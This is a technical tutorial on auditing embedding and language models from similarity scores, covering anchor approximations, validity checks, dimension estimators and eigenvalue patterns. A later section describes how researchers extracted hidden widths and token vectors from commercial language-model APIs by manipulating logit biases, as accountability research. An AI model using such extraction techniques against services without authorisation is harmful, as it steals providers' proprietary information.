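In a two-dimensional example, unit vectors a, b, c and d lie at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, and a and b are the anchors. The scores of c against the anchors are −0.5 and 0.5, and those of d are −1 and −0.5. Multiplying c's scores by W⁻¹ gives the weights −1 and 1, so c = b − a. The estimated score of c against d is then −1 × (−1) + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. This matches the true score, the cosine of 60 degrees, although the auditor never queried that pair.

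*Sublinear Time Approximation of Text Similarity Matrices* (Ray, Monath and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works. The formula replaces each embedding with its projection onto the space that the anchors span, so the estimate is exact if the anchors span the space of all the items. For embeddings with 768 entries, 768 linearly independent anchors are enough. The auditor needs 768 × 9,232 scores between anchors and other items, plus 294,528 among the anchors, for a total of about 7.4 million, or 15% of all pairs. If a search service returns a complete row of scores for each query, the auditor needs 768 queries instead of 10,000.

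The saving depends on how many dimensions the test items occupy. If they fill a space of 3,072 dimensions, the anchors need 26 million scores, more than half of the full matrix. If they occupy only 50 dimensions, as the face embeddings in the previous section roughly did, 50 anchors and half a million scores are enough.

The auditor can check the result without further queries, using the length test from the previous section. If a unit vector's estimated similarity with itself is below 1, the shortfall is the squared length of the part of the vector outside the anchors' span. The estimated score for two items can be off by at most the square root of the product of their shortfalls. With a single anchor, this limit is Schubert's bound. For example, if the shortfalls are 0.04 and 0.01, the error is at most 0.02.

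Anchors chosen at random can fail when some direction appears in only a few items. Suppose ten of the 10,000 documents are in a language that none of the others use. A random choice of 768 anchors misses all ten about 45% of the time, and the estimated matrix then leaves out whatever is unique to that language. Talwalkar and Rostamizadeh (2014), in *Matrix Coherence and the Nyström Method*, measure this risk by coherence, which ranges from 1, when every direction is spread evenly over the n items, to √n, when some direction appears in only one item. Their guarantee requires a number of random anchors that grows with the square of the coherence. They tested seven datasets, reducing each similarity matrix to rank 100. About 100 random anchors reproduced five of the matrices exactly, but even 200 failed to do so for the other two, one of which they had built to have high coherence.

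Choosing the anchors one at a time reduces this risk. *Sublinear Time Low-Rank Approximation of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (Musco and Woodruff, 2017) describes adaptive sampling, which picks each new anchor with a probability proportional to its current shortfall. After a few dozen anchors in the common languages, the ten unusual documents would still have large shortfalls, so the procedure would soon pick one of them. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) covers randomly pivoted Cholesky, a closely related algorithm designed to read as few scores as possible.

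The method also fails when W has eigenvalues close to zero, because inverting W magnifies errors in the scores. Two anchors with a cosine of 0.999 give W an eigenvalue of 0.001 or less, and the inverse multiplies some errors a thousandfold. Ray and colleagues found that the standard method failed on scores from a language model that reads two sentences together, because the anchor matrices often had eigenvalues near zero. They fixed this by finding the most negative eigenvalue of the score matrix for a random sample twice the size of the anchor set, then adding 1.5 times its magnitude to the diagonal. The fix worked well in classification and sentence-similarity tasks, but it has no error bound and it changes the eigenvalues. An auditor who needs the spectrum would do better to use more anchors than dimensions and drop the smallest eigenvalues of W before inverting it.

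### How few scores are enough

No method can do much better than anchors in general. Musco and Woodruff prove that a method needs at least on the order of nk/ε scores to approximate a similarity matrix for n items with a squared error at most 1 + ε times that of the best k-dimensional approximation. Their algorithm comes close to that number when ε is not too small. It uses the fact that no score in a matrix of inner products can exceed the larger of the two items' scores with themselves, so the auditor can rule out very large scores among the pairs they haven't queried.

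In *Tight Kernel Query Complexity of Kernel Ridge Regression and Kernel k-means Clustering*, Fernández, Woodruff and Yasuda (2019) prove the same nk/ε bound for dividing items into k clusters with close to the smallest possible total squared distance to the cluster centers. For ridge regression, a linear readout with a penalty on large weights, k is replaced by a soft count of the eigenvalues that are large compared with the penalty. These are worst-case bounds, and they hold even if the auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. For items drawn from k well-separated bell-shaped clusters, their algorithm needs only n/ε scores, up to logarithmic factors.

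The hardest similarity matrices contain many small groups of identical items, with each group unrelated to the others. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Shamir (2014) use such matrices in *On the Complexity of Learning with Kernels* to show that an auditor with a budget of B scores can sometimes do little better than pick √B items at random, score them all against each other and ignore the rest. In these cases, the excess error of a readout with limited weights falls in proportion to B^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many scores.

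Large eigenvalues take fewer scores to estimate. Bhattacharjee, Dexter and colleagues (2021), in *Sublinear Time Eigenvalue Approximation via Random Sampling*, pick s of the n items at random, compute the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix and multiply them by n/s. Swartworth and Woodruff (2024), in *Tight Sampling Bounds for Eigenvalue Approximation*, prove that a sample of about 1/ε² items, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate every eigenvalue to within εn at least two-thirds of the time, however large n is. If we ignore the constants and logarithmic factors, 500 items and 124,750 scores give an ε of about 0.045, which is an error of up to 450 for 10,000 items. The eigenvalues add up to 10,000, so a direction that accounts for 2% of the total has an eigenvalue of 200, and the error could hide it.

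Estimates of small eigenvalues can be badly wrong. If 10,000 embeddings are all at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1, but scaling up a sample of 500 gives an estimate of 20 for 500 of them and 0 for the rest. Sampling also tends to miss rare structure. Musco and Woodruff give the example of a matrix of n items that are all unrelated except for one hidden pair of duplicates. The pair raises the top eigenvalue from 1 to 2, but finding it takes a number of queries proportional to n².

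### Repeating queries

An auditor can measure noise by submitting a few hundred of the pairs several times, on different days and in both orders. The standard deviation of a pair's repeated scores, σ, estimates the random error in a single score. Averaging k repeats divides this error by √k.

Getting the same score each time a query is repeated doesn't prove that the score is accurate. A service that rounds its scores or stores earlier answers will return the same wrong number every time, and so may a provider that adds noise on purpose. Elastic's *query dsl dense vector query* documents an option in the Elasticsearch search engine that computes scores from a compressed, "lossy" version of the stored vectors. According to a preview of the same documentation, Elastic's *Dense vector query*, the scores within one query may mix compressed and full-precision values while an index is changing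 format. A score that changes when the query and the stored document are swapped can be a sign of this.

### Checking that the scores could be cosines

A matrix of cosines is symmetric, has ones on its diagonal and has no negative eigenvalues. Sometimes three scores are enough to show that something is wrong, as in the first section's table, with 0.9 for a against b, 0.9 for b against c and 0 for a against c. Raising the 0 to 0.1 doesn't make the table valid, because Schubert's bound requires the third cosine to be within 0.19 of 0.81, so at least 0.62. With 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.22. The squared length of a − 1.5b + c, calculated from the same scores, is −0.95, which is impossible for any vector. The squared terms and the a–c term add up to 1 + 2.25 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.45, and the terms with b subtract 5.4.

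Checking every set of three items is not enough. Unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees have cosines of 0.71 between neighbours, 0 between items two steps apart, and −0.71 between the first and last. If a service clips negative scores to 0, every set of three items still passes, but the four-item matrix has an eigenvalue of about −0.14.

For a large matrix, the auditor can test random subsets of items. A negative eigenvalue in any subset's matrix proves that the whole matrix has one (Bakshi, Chepurko and Jayaram, 2020, *Testing Positive Semi-Definiteness via Random Submatrices*). Nenadov and Verlinde (2026), in *Positive semidefiniteness of random submatrices*, show that if every valid matrix differs from the observed one by a mean squared amount of at least ε per entry, the matrix for a random subset of a constant times 1/ε items has a negative eigenvalue at least half the time. With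 ten independent subsets, the chance of missing the problem is less than one in a thousand. The test can still miss violations that affect only a few items.

Small negative eigenvalues may be due to noise alone. In a matrix of n items, independent errors with standard deviation σ can push a zero eigenvalue down to about −2σ√n. Rounding to two decimals gives errors with a σ of about 0.003, so it could produce eigenvalues near −0.6 in a matrix of 10,000 items. In a matrix of three items, rounding can shift an eigenvalue by at most 0.01, so it can't be the cause of an eigenvalue of −0.22.

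### What a failed check suggests

Asymmetric scores suggest that the service encodes queries and documents differently. For example, one interface from Cohere, which sells embedding models, requires callers to label each input as a search query, a search document, or text for classification or clustering. An auditor who can set such a label should use the same one for every item. Otherwise, a common remedy is to average the scores from the two orders, which worked well for Ray and colleagues when they approximated asymmetric matrices. But the average need not be a matrix of inner products. Suppose x and y are encoded as (1, 0) and (0, 1) when they are queries, and as (0, 1) and (1, 0) when they are documents. Each then scores 1 against the other and 0 against itself. This matrix is already symmetric, so averaging doesn't change it, and it has an eigenvalue of −1, which a matrix of inner products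 cannot have.

A diagonal that varies from item to item, in an otherwise valid matrix, suggests that the scores are raw inner products rather than cosines. Dividing each score by the square roots of the two items' diagonal entries turns it into a cosine, and those square roots are the lengths of the embeddings. A diagonal with the same value everywhere, such as 2 or 100, suggests that the service has rescaled its scores.

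Large negative eigenvalues in a symmetric matrix may mean that the service uses a reranker, also called a cross-encoder, which processes both inputs together and outputs a score without producing an embedding for either. There may then be no hidden vectors to audit. Ray and colleagues found that matrices from such models often have relatively few negative eigenvalues, and very few large ones, so a matrix with only a few small negative eigenvalues could still come from a reranker.

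Missing scores can have the same effect. If three items have cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.62, a service that reports only cosines of 0.8 or more will leave out the 0.62. An auditor who fills the gap with 0 recreates the impossible table from the first section, even though the service's embeddings are ordinary.

Some nonlinear rescalings fail the checks and others pass. Unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosines of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and their matrix has eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 0. If the service reports square roots of the cosines, the smallest eigenvalue falls to −0.19 and the matrix fails. If it reports squares, the eigenvalues are 1.71, 1 and 0.29, so the matrix passes every check but appears to come from vectors in three dimensions rather than two. Squared cosines always pass, because multiplying two valid matrices entry by entry gives another valid matrix.

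One common linear rescaling also passes these checks. Elastic's *vector similarity techniques and scoring* explains that Lucene, the library underneath Elasticsearch, allows only positive scores, so Elasticsearch has to convert raw similarities. An answer on Elastic's forum, in *Compare a vector to a list of vectors contained in each document*, tells a user to add 1 to the cosine. Halving the result gives (1 + cosine)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when an item is compared with itself. These scores are the exact cosines of different unit vectors, made by appending a 1 to each original unit vector and dividing by √2, so no check on the matrix can detect the change.

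The extra entry is the same for every item, so centering removes it. For the previous section's vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, rescaling changes the eigenvalues from 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to 2.19, 0.75 and 0.06. After centering, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.17 and 0 for the cosines and 0.75, 0.08 and 0 for the rescaled scores. The second set is exactly half the first, so any measure that doesn't depend on overall scale, such as the effective dimension, is the same for both.

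## Estimating how many dimensions a representation uses

Once a similarity matrix has passed the checks above, an auditor can use it to estimate how many dimensions the model uses for the test items. "Dimensions" can mean any of four quantities, which can differ greatly for the same model.

Suppose a model's embeddings have 3,072 entries and it arranges the twelve months in a circle, 30 degrees apart. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report a circle of months in language models in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Suppose also that the circle is centered away from the origin, so that two months an angle θ apart on the circle have a similarity score of (1 + cos θ)/2. January then scores 0.93 with February and 0 with July. The similarity matrix for the twelve months has eigenvalues 6, 3 and 3, plus nine zeros.

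| Quantity | What it counts | Value for the months |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Entries in an embedding | 3,072 |
| Rank | Directions the items span, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues | 3, or 2 after centering |
| Effective dimension | Directions, weighted by how much of the total each one carries | 2.67, or 2 after centering |
| Intrinsic dimension | Coordinates needed to say where an item is on a curve or surface | 1 |

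The rank can't exceed the width, and the effective dimension can't exceed the rank. Similarity scores therefore give only a lower limit on the width, and that limit is 3 here. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the position around the circle, is enough to locate a month, even though a circle doesn't fit on a straight line.

### The participation ratio

To get an effective dimension, divide each eigenvalue by the total to find its share. Then imagine picking a direction at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and picking again. The chance that both picks land on the same direction is the sum of the squared shares. If D directions have equal shares, this chance is 1/D, so one divided by the chance gives back D. The participation ratio applies the same rule to unequal shares:

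effective dimension = 1/Σp² = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

The months' shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their squares add up to 0.375, and 1/0.375 is 2.67.

Unlike the rank, the participation ratio barely responds to tiny eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues of 1 give a participation ratio of 3, and adding a fourth of 0.01 raises the rank to 4 but the participation ratio only to 3.02. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) cites earlier work which found that when the participation ratio is 20, for example, the 20 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

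Other soft counts treat small eigenvalues differently. Suppose one eigenvalue makes up 90% of the total and ten others make up 1% each. The participation ratio is 1.23. In *Rank Is Not Capacity*, Nakis, Promponas and colleagues (2026) prefer the Shannon effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the shares, which is 1.74 here. Counting the eigenvalues that are at least 5% as large as the top one gives 1, but lowering the cut-off to 1% gives 11. A reported dimension therefore means very little unless the auditor states which count they used.

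The participation ratio is convenient for an auditor because it doesn't require computing eigenvalues. For n items scored by cosine, the eigenvalues of the score matrix add up to n and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared scores. The uncentered participation ratio is therefore n² divided by that sum, or one divided by the average squared score.

### Why small test sets give low estimates

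An effective dimension calculated this way from a few hundred inputs is usually too low. Suppose the true value, the one an unlimited supply of similar inputs would give, is 100. Without centering, the squared score of two different inputs then averages 0.01. An auditor submits 200 inputs and averages all 40,000 squared entries of the matrix. The 200 diagonal entries equal 1 because each compares an input with itself. The other 39,800 average 0.01 and add up to about 398. The overall average is 598/40,000 = 0.01495, and its reciprocal gives an estimate of about 67.

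Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation for P inputs and Q observed coordinates:

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value).

The Q term matters in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons in a brain area. It drops out for an auditor because a similarity score normally uses every entry of the embedding. For 200 inputs and a true value of 100, the remaining terms add up to 1/200 + 1/100 = 0.015, so the estimate is again 1/0.015, or about 67.

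With 50 inputs the estimate would be 33, and with 1,000 it would be 91. Getting within 5% of the true value would take 1,900 inputs, or 1.8 million scores. The bias also makes differences between models look smaller. With 200 inputs, a model with a true value of 1,000 gets an estimate of 167, so it appears to use 2.5 times as many dimensions as the first model when it really uses ten times as many.

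The approximation assumes that P, Q and the true value are all large and that the embeddings have roughly equal lengths. Unit vectors have exactly equal lengths before centering. If a service returns raw inner products and some embeddings are much longer than others, the long ones dominate, and the bias is the same as with fewer inputs. When the effective fraction of long embeddings is one half, 200 inputs give the same bias as 100, and the estimate falls from 67 to 50.

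### Averaging only over distinct inputs

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out every term that pairs an input with itself. In the example above, the auditor only has to drop the diagonal. The remaining squared scores average 0.01, which gives an estimate of 100 dimensions.

Centering complicates this, because the average embedding comes from the same inputs, so subtracting it makes each input meet itself again. The full estimator therefore averages over sets of four different inputs, i, j, k and l. For cosines, with s for a score, it rearranges to a ratio of two averages:

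- the numerator is the average of (1 − s_ij)(1 − s_kl);
- the denominator is the average of (s_ik − s_il − s_jk + s_jl)²/4.

The bracketed expression in the denominator is the inner product of two differences, embedding i minus embedding j and embedding k minus embedding l. Taking differences cancels the average embedding, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate it. When a representation uses many directions, two such differences are usually close to perpendicular, which makes the denominator small and the ratio large. The numerator corrects for the lengths of the differences.

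For example, suppose the average score between different inputs is 0.4 and the numerator is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the bracketed expression has an average square of 0.0144, the denominator is 0.0036 and the effective dimension is 100. Without centering, the average squared score would be at least 0.4² = 0.16, so the effective dimension would be at most 6.25, because about 40% of the total would lie along the average embedding.

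This estimator uses only similarity scores, so an auditor can compute it without seeing the embeddings. There are about 1.55 billion ordered sets of four among 200 inputs, but Chun and colleagues expand the averages over these sets into matrix sums that a computer can calculate quickly. They also give a correction for unobserved coordinates, which requires the individual entries of the embeddings. An auditor does not need this correction if the scores already use all the coordinates.

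The ratio still has a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased result. Chun and colleagues noticed this bias in their synthetic test when there were very few inputs or coordinates, and even then it was negligible compared with the bias of the other estimators.

### Where the correction can go wrong

Near-duplicates bring the original bias back. Suppose the 200 inputs are 100 CVs, each in two versions with different first names, as in the matched design from the previous section. Each version has one near-copy among the other 199 inputs, with a squared score close to 1. In the uncentered example, the average over distinct inputs is then about 1/199 + 0.01 = 0.015, and the "corrected" estimate is 67 again. The auditor should use one version of each CV, or skip every set that contains two versions of the same CV.

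The usual bootstrap for error bars draws inputs with replacement, so some inputs appear twice and have a similarity of 1 with their copies. Repeating the calculation on random subsets drawn without replacement avoids these duplicates.

The correction also assumes that the inputs are a random sample from a larger population. The twelve months are the whole population, so their centered effective dimension is exactly 2, but the correction gives 2.2. Chun and colleagues provide another version for a finite population of known size, which returns the uncorrected value when the sample includes the whole population.

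If the sample is random but unbalanced, the auditor can reweight it. For example, if 80% of the CVs are in English and 20% in French, and the auditor wants the effective dimension for an even mix, each English CV gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each French CV gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The auditor then multiplies each term in the averages by the weights of the inputs in it. The effective dimension depends on the kind of input as well as the model, so a model that uses 100 dimensions for CVs may use many more for general text.

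Noise in the scores also lowers the estimate, because a random error with standard deviation σ adds σ² to the average squared score. With σ = 0.05, an average of 0.01 becomes 0.0125, and the estimate falls from 100 to 80. Chun and colleagues correct for this by multiplying two independent measurements instead of squaring one. An auditor can do the same by querying every pair twice, since independent errors average out. This doesn't work for errors that repeat, such as rounding, but rounding to two decimals adds less than 0.00001 to the average, which hardly matters here.

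### Tests on synthetic data and a language model

Chun and colleagues tested the corrected estimator on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise. They varied the number of inputs with 100 coordinates observed, then varied the number of coordinates with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both. For 200 inputs and 100 coordinates, their formula gives a naive estimate of about 29, even without noise.

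Their language-model test is closer to an auditor's situation. They ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the 4,096 numbers in each hidden layer at the last token of each sentence. Then they estimated the dimension from random subsets of the sentences. Because all the coordinates were available, the estimator that corrects only for the sampling of inputs did about as well as the one that also corrects for unobserved coordinates. The simpler estimator uses only inner products, so an auditor with accurate inner products would get the same result.

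With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimate was far too low in every layer. It still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and falling again, but it hid finer differences between layers. The test shows that the corrected estimate is stable as the sample shrinks, but not that it is right, because no one knows the true dimension of these layers. Chun and colleagues found the same stability in four sets of recordings from mouse, monkey and human brains.

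### Dimensions of curved surfaces

The participation ratio counts straight directions, so it can't show that the months lie on a curve. One way to find the intrinsic dimension is to compute the ratio on a small enough patch, where a curve is nearly straight. For points spread evenly over a 60-degree arc of a circle, the centered participation ratio is about 1.04, compared with 2 for the whole circle.

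TwoNN, a popular alternative, uses only the distances from each item to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is therefore 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/d, so an average of 0.5 means two dimensions. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) describes this kind of estimator as suited to curved, unevenly sampled surfaces, and cites a 2019 finding that a lower intrinsic dimension is associated with better performance on new data.

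An auditor can compute the distances from the scores, since two unit vectors with cosine s are √(2 − 2s) apart. But the method depends on the highest scores, where a small error changes the distance most. Suppose an item's two nearest neighbours score 0.994 and 0.976, which makes the second twice as far away as the first. If the scores are rounded to 0.99 and 0.98, the second appears only 1.41 times as far away. Rounding halves the logarithm of this ratio, and if that happened throughout the data, it would double the estimated dimension.

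Noise has a similar effect, because at short range it scatters points off the surface as well as along it. In Chun and colleagues' test on noisy synthetic curved data, TwoNN greatly overestimated the intrinsic dimension. Their own estimator, restricted to the points within a small radius of each item, approached the correct value as the radius shrank. The uncorrected participation ratio on the same small patches was too low, as expected from the bias formula when a patch contains only a few points. The corrected version needs at least four points.

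### Inferring a surface from distances alone

An auditor can look for patterns in the eigenvalues of the whole distance matrix instead of looking at small patches. Bogomolny, Bohigas and Schmit, in *Spectral properties of distance matrices*, studied points spread at random over simple surfaces. The distance matrix of these points has one large positive eigenvalue because all its entries are positive or zero. In the Euclidean and spherical cases, all the other eigenvalues are negative or zero. On a symmetric surface, the large negative eigenvalues fall into groups of nearly equal values.

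Suppose the distance between two months is the number of steps around the calendar, so that January is 1 from December and 6 from July. The eigenvalues of the distance matrix are 36, then −14.93, −2 and −1.07, each appearing twice, and five zeros. The eigenvectors are waves around the circle. The non-zero wave eigenvalues come in pairs because shifting a wave by a quarter of its length gives another wave that fits the circle equally well. The most negative eigenvalue appears three times on the surface of a ball and four times on its three-dimensional counterpart. The intrinsic dimension of a sphere is therefore one less than the number of times this eigenvalue appears.

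Halperin (2026), in *I-BBS*, turns this into an inference method that needs only a distance matrix. Real embeddings also vary in directions unrelated to the surface. For instance, the months' names differ in length and in how common they are. This extra variation moves all the eigenvalues together, so the auditor can't identify the surface from them one by one. *I-BBS* instead uses two features that persist despite the variation. The first is the size of the group next to the large positive eigenvalue, which determines the dimension. The second is a rule, with no adjustable parameters, for how the groups' positions shrink as the noise grows.

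Halperin tested the method on synthetic spheres of one, two and three dimensions. Group sizes were much more stable under noise than the rate at which the eigenvalues fall off, which is the more obvious clue to the dimension. According to Bogomolny and colleagues, the nth eigenvalue falls roughly as n to the power −2 on a curve, −1.5 on a surface and −1.33 in three dimensions. These exponents get closer together as the dimension rises, so a small error in measuring one can change the estimated dimension. Group sizes are easier to tell apart because they are whole numbers, such as two or three. In a blind test, the method recovered both the sphere and the type of noise from a single distance matrix.

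An auditor still has reason to treat the method as unproven for ordinary test sets, because spheres are highly symmetric and a model's arrangement of CVs or faces probably isn't. Bogomolny and colleagues also find that the groups are visible only among roughly the first √N eigenvalues of a matrix for N items, or about 20 for a test set of 400. Halperin defers neural network applications to two companion papers.

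### Why a Gaussian kernel has full rank

Some systems return a nonlinear function of distance instead of a cosine or inner product. One example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The rank of a Gaussian similarity matrix gives no information about the width of the embedding.

Suppose a model's embeddings have one entry, and three items are at 0, 1 and 2. Their matrix of inner products has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 5. Gaussian scores with σ = 1 are 0.61 for neighbours and 0.14 for the two ends, and the matrix of these scores has eigenvalues 1.93, 0.86 and 0.21. That matrix has rank 3 and an uncentered participation ratio of 2.0, although the embeddings have only one dimension.

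This happens because the Gaussian kernel is an inner product in a space with infinitely many dimensions. For one-number embeddings and σ = 1, it factors as

exp(−(x − y)²/2) = exp(−x²/2) exp(−y²/2) (1 + xy + (xy)²/2! + (xy)³/3! + …).

Each term in the last bracket is a function of x times the same function of y, so each term adds one dimension, and the series has infinitely many terms. The new coordinates are 1, x, x²/√(2!), x³/√(3!) and so on, all multiplied by exp(−x²/2). Any number of different items have linearly independent coordinates in this space, so a Gaussian matrix for 10,000 different items has rank 10,000. In practice, rounding makes many of the smallest eigenvalues indistinguishable from zero.

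With a Gaussian kernel, the effective dimension depends heavily on σ. As σ shrinks, every score between different items approaches 0, every eigenvalue approaches 1, and the effective dimension approaches the number of items. An auditor who knows that the kernel is Gaussian can recover the squared distances by taking logarithms. In the example, multiplying the logarithm of each score by −2 gives squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and applying the centering formula for squared distances leaves one non-zero eigenvalue. An unknown σ changes only the scale of these distances, so it affects neither the rank nor the participation ratio.

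The intrinsic dimension stays the same even without this step. The Gaussian kernel maps the line to a curve that spans infinitely many dimensions, but the curve itself is still one-dimensional. Distances between close neighbours in the new space are nearly proportional to the original ones, so an estimator based on nearest neighbours still gives about 1 if the items are dense enough.

### Reading a language model's width from its logits

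As the first section noted, a language model's logits occupy a space with no more dimensions than its hidden vector, so their rank gives information about that width. For example, if a model has a hidden width of 2 and its three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third token's logit is always the sum of the other two. If an auditor makes a table with a row of logits for each prompt, its rank therefore never exceeds 2, however many prompts there are.

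*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rank of the logit table equals the hidden width if the prompts' hidden vectors and the token vectors each span the whole hidden space. An auditor needs more prompts than the width, and logits for more tokens than the width, but not for the whole vocabulary. Log probabilities also work, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit for a given prompt, which changes the table's rank by at most one.

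Rounding errors make every eigenvalue non-zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the table multiplied by its own transpose. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048 and then stopped. The estimate was within one of the model's width for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, although the width is 768. Carlini and colleagues attribute this difference to the model itself, whose hidden vectors effectively use only 757 dimensions. An auditor who measures rank therefore learns how many dimensions the model uses, which may be slightly fewer than its width.

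In 2024, Carlini and colleagues did this on commercial services whose interfaces returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens but let callers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. They varied these adjustments from query to query to reconstruct complete logit vectors. For under $20, they confirmed that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and extracted the models' token vectors up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), found the same weakness at about the same time and argued that customers could use it to hold providers to account. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini's team warned them.

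Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, show how much an auditor can recover with what remains. Their method, NightVision, assumes that the service returns only the log probability of the token it actually produced. It works as follows:

1. Find prompts that make the next token hard to predict, such as odd sequences of emoji, Braille and characters from several scripts.
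2. Sample each prompt up to a million times, at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common.
3. Keep a set of prompts and tokens for which every token has appeared at least once under every prompt, which gives a table with no gaps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the table's inner products, find the point where they stop falling steeply, and round to a multiple of 128.

Across 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096, the average error was 23%, so a typical estimate for a width of 4,096 would be about 3,150 or 5,050. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. On the hardest dense models, which use the whole network for every token, the errors were 49–64%. Rounding to a multiple of 128 makes some error unavoidable for a width of 576, which is 11% away from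 the nearest multiples.

Too few samples push the estimate down, for the same reason that 200 test items can't reveal more than 200 directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the steep part appeared to end well below that even with the largest budget, about 800 billion tokens. An auditor should treat such a result as a lower limit. The median budget was around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. That is 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method needs for similar accuracy.

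Ellis and colleagues ran the open models themselves, so they haven't shown that the method works against a commercial service with rate limits and hidden instructions. The method can't work on the reasoning models that return no log probabilities. Providers can also distort the logits they release, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes that spoil the rank estimate while keeping the model useful. Even tiny random changes give the table full rank, so the auditor must either decide which eigenvalues are too large to be noise or choose the rank that best predicts logits held back from the fit.

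## Finding groups, hierarchies and cycles in the eigenvalues

The effective dimension reduces a spectrum to one number, which gives little information about how the test items relate to each other. Groups, family trees and cycles each produce a recognizable pattern in the individual eigenvalues if the pattern is strong enough to stand out from the noise in the scores.

### Four equal groups

Suppose an auditor submits 100 documents, 25 in each of four languages. Two documents score 0.5 if they share a language and 0.2 if they don't. Each score is then a sum of up to three parts: 0.2 for every pair, another 0.3 if the languages match, and another 0.5 for a document's score with itself. The eigenvectors follow from this split:

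- Equal weights on all 100 documents give an eigenvalue of 28, because each row adds up to 1 + 24 × 0.5 + 75 × 0.2.
- Weights that are constant within each language and add up to zero, such as 1 for English, −1 for French and 0 for the other two, give an eigenvalue of 8. The 0.2 part cancels and the others contribute 25 × 0.3 + 0.5. Four languages allow three independent patterns like this, so the 8 appears three times.
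- Weights that add up to zero within every language give 0.5, because only a document's score with itself doesn't cancel. Each language allows 24 independent patterns, so the 0.5 appears 96 times.

The eigenvalues add up to 28 + 24 + 48 = 100, as they should for 100 unit vectors. Centering turns the 28 into 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the auditor sees three eigenvalues of 8 far above 96 eigenvalues of 0.5. The four languages produce only three large eigenvalues because their averages add up to zero after centering, so any three determine the fourth.

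In general, with m items per group and scores of w within groups and b between them, the large eigenvalues are m(w − b) + (1 − w). The first term is the group signal, here 25 × 0.3 = 7.5, and the second is the background. Doubling the number of documents per language doubles the signal but leaves the background at 0.5.

The eigenvectors show which documents belong together. If the auditor rebuilds the points by classical scaling and keeps the axes for the three large eigenvalues, all the documents in one language fall on the same point, and the four points form a regular tetrahedron. Real documents would scatter around these points, but a clustering algorithm could still find the groups without labels. The effective dimension would not reveal the groups, because the 96 small eigenvalues make up two-thirds of the total and raise it to 24 after centering.

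### Crossed attributes and hierarchies

Four groups can produce three equal eigenvalues or another pattern, depending on how the groups relate to each other, as these three arrangements of 100 items show.

| Arrangement | Scores between different items | Eigenvalues after centering (leaving out the 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated groups | 0.5 in the same group, 0.2 otherwise | 8, 8, 8, then 0.5 (96 times) |
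| Two crossed attributes, such as English or French and law or medicine | 0.5 if both match, 0.35 if one matches, 0.2 if neither does | 8, 8, then 0.5 (97 times) |
| A hierarchy of two branches with two groups each | 0.5 in the same group, 0.35 in the same branch, 0.2 otherwise | 11.75, 4.25, 4.25, then 0.5 (96 times) |

With crossed attributes, one axis separates the languages and another separates the topics, so the four groups form a square in a plane. An auditor who counted the two large eigenvalues and added one would report three groups, so this method gives only a lower limit on the number of groups.

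The hierarchy makes the eigenvalues fall in steps. The contrast between the two branches has an eigenvalue of 11.75, which is the sum of 50 × 0.15 from the branches, 25 × 0.15 from the groups and 0.5 from the background. A contrast between two groups in the same branch has only the group and background parts, so its eigenvalue is 4.25. Each further level of branching would add a lower step with more eigenvalues on it.

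Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, prove a general version for trees in which every branch splits in two. They assume that similarity is positive and falls with distance along the tree. The top eigenvector then has the same sign everywhere and varies only with depth. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, the leading one for a larger subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as the leading one for a smaller subtree, so broad distinctions come before fine ones.

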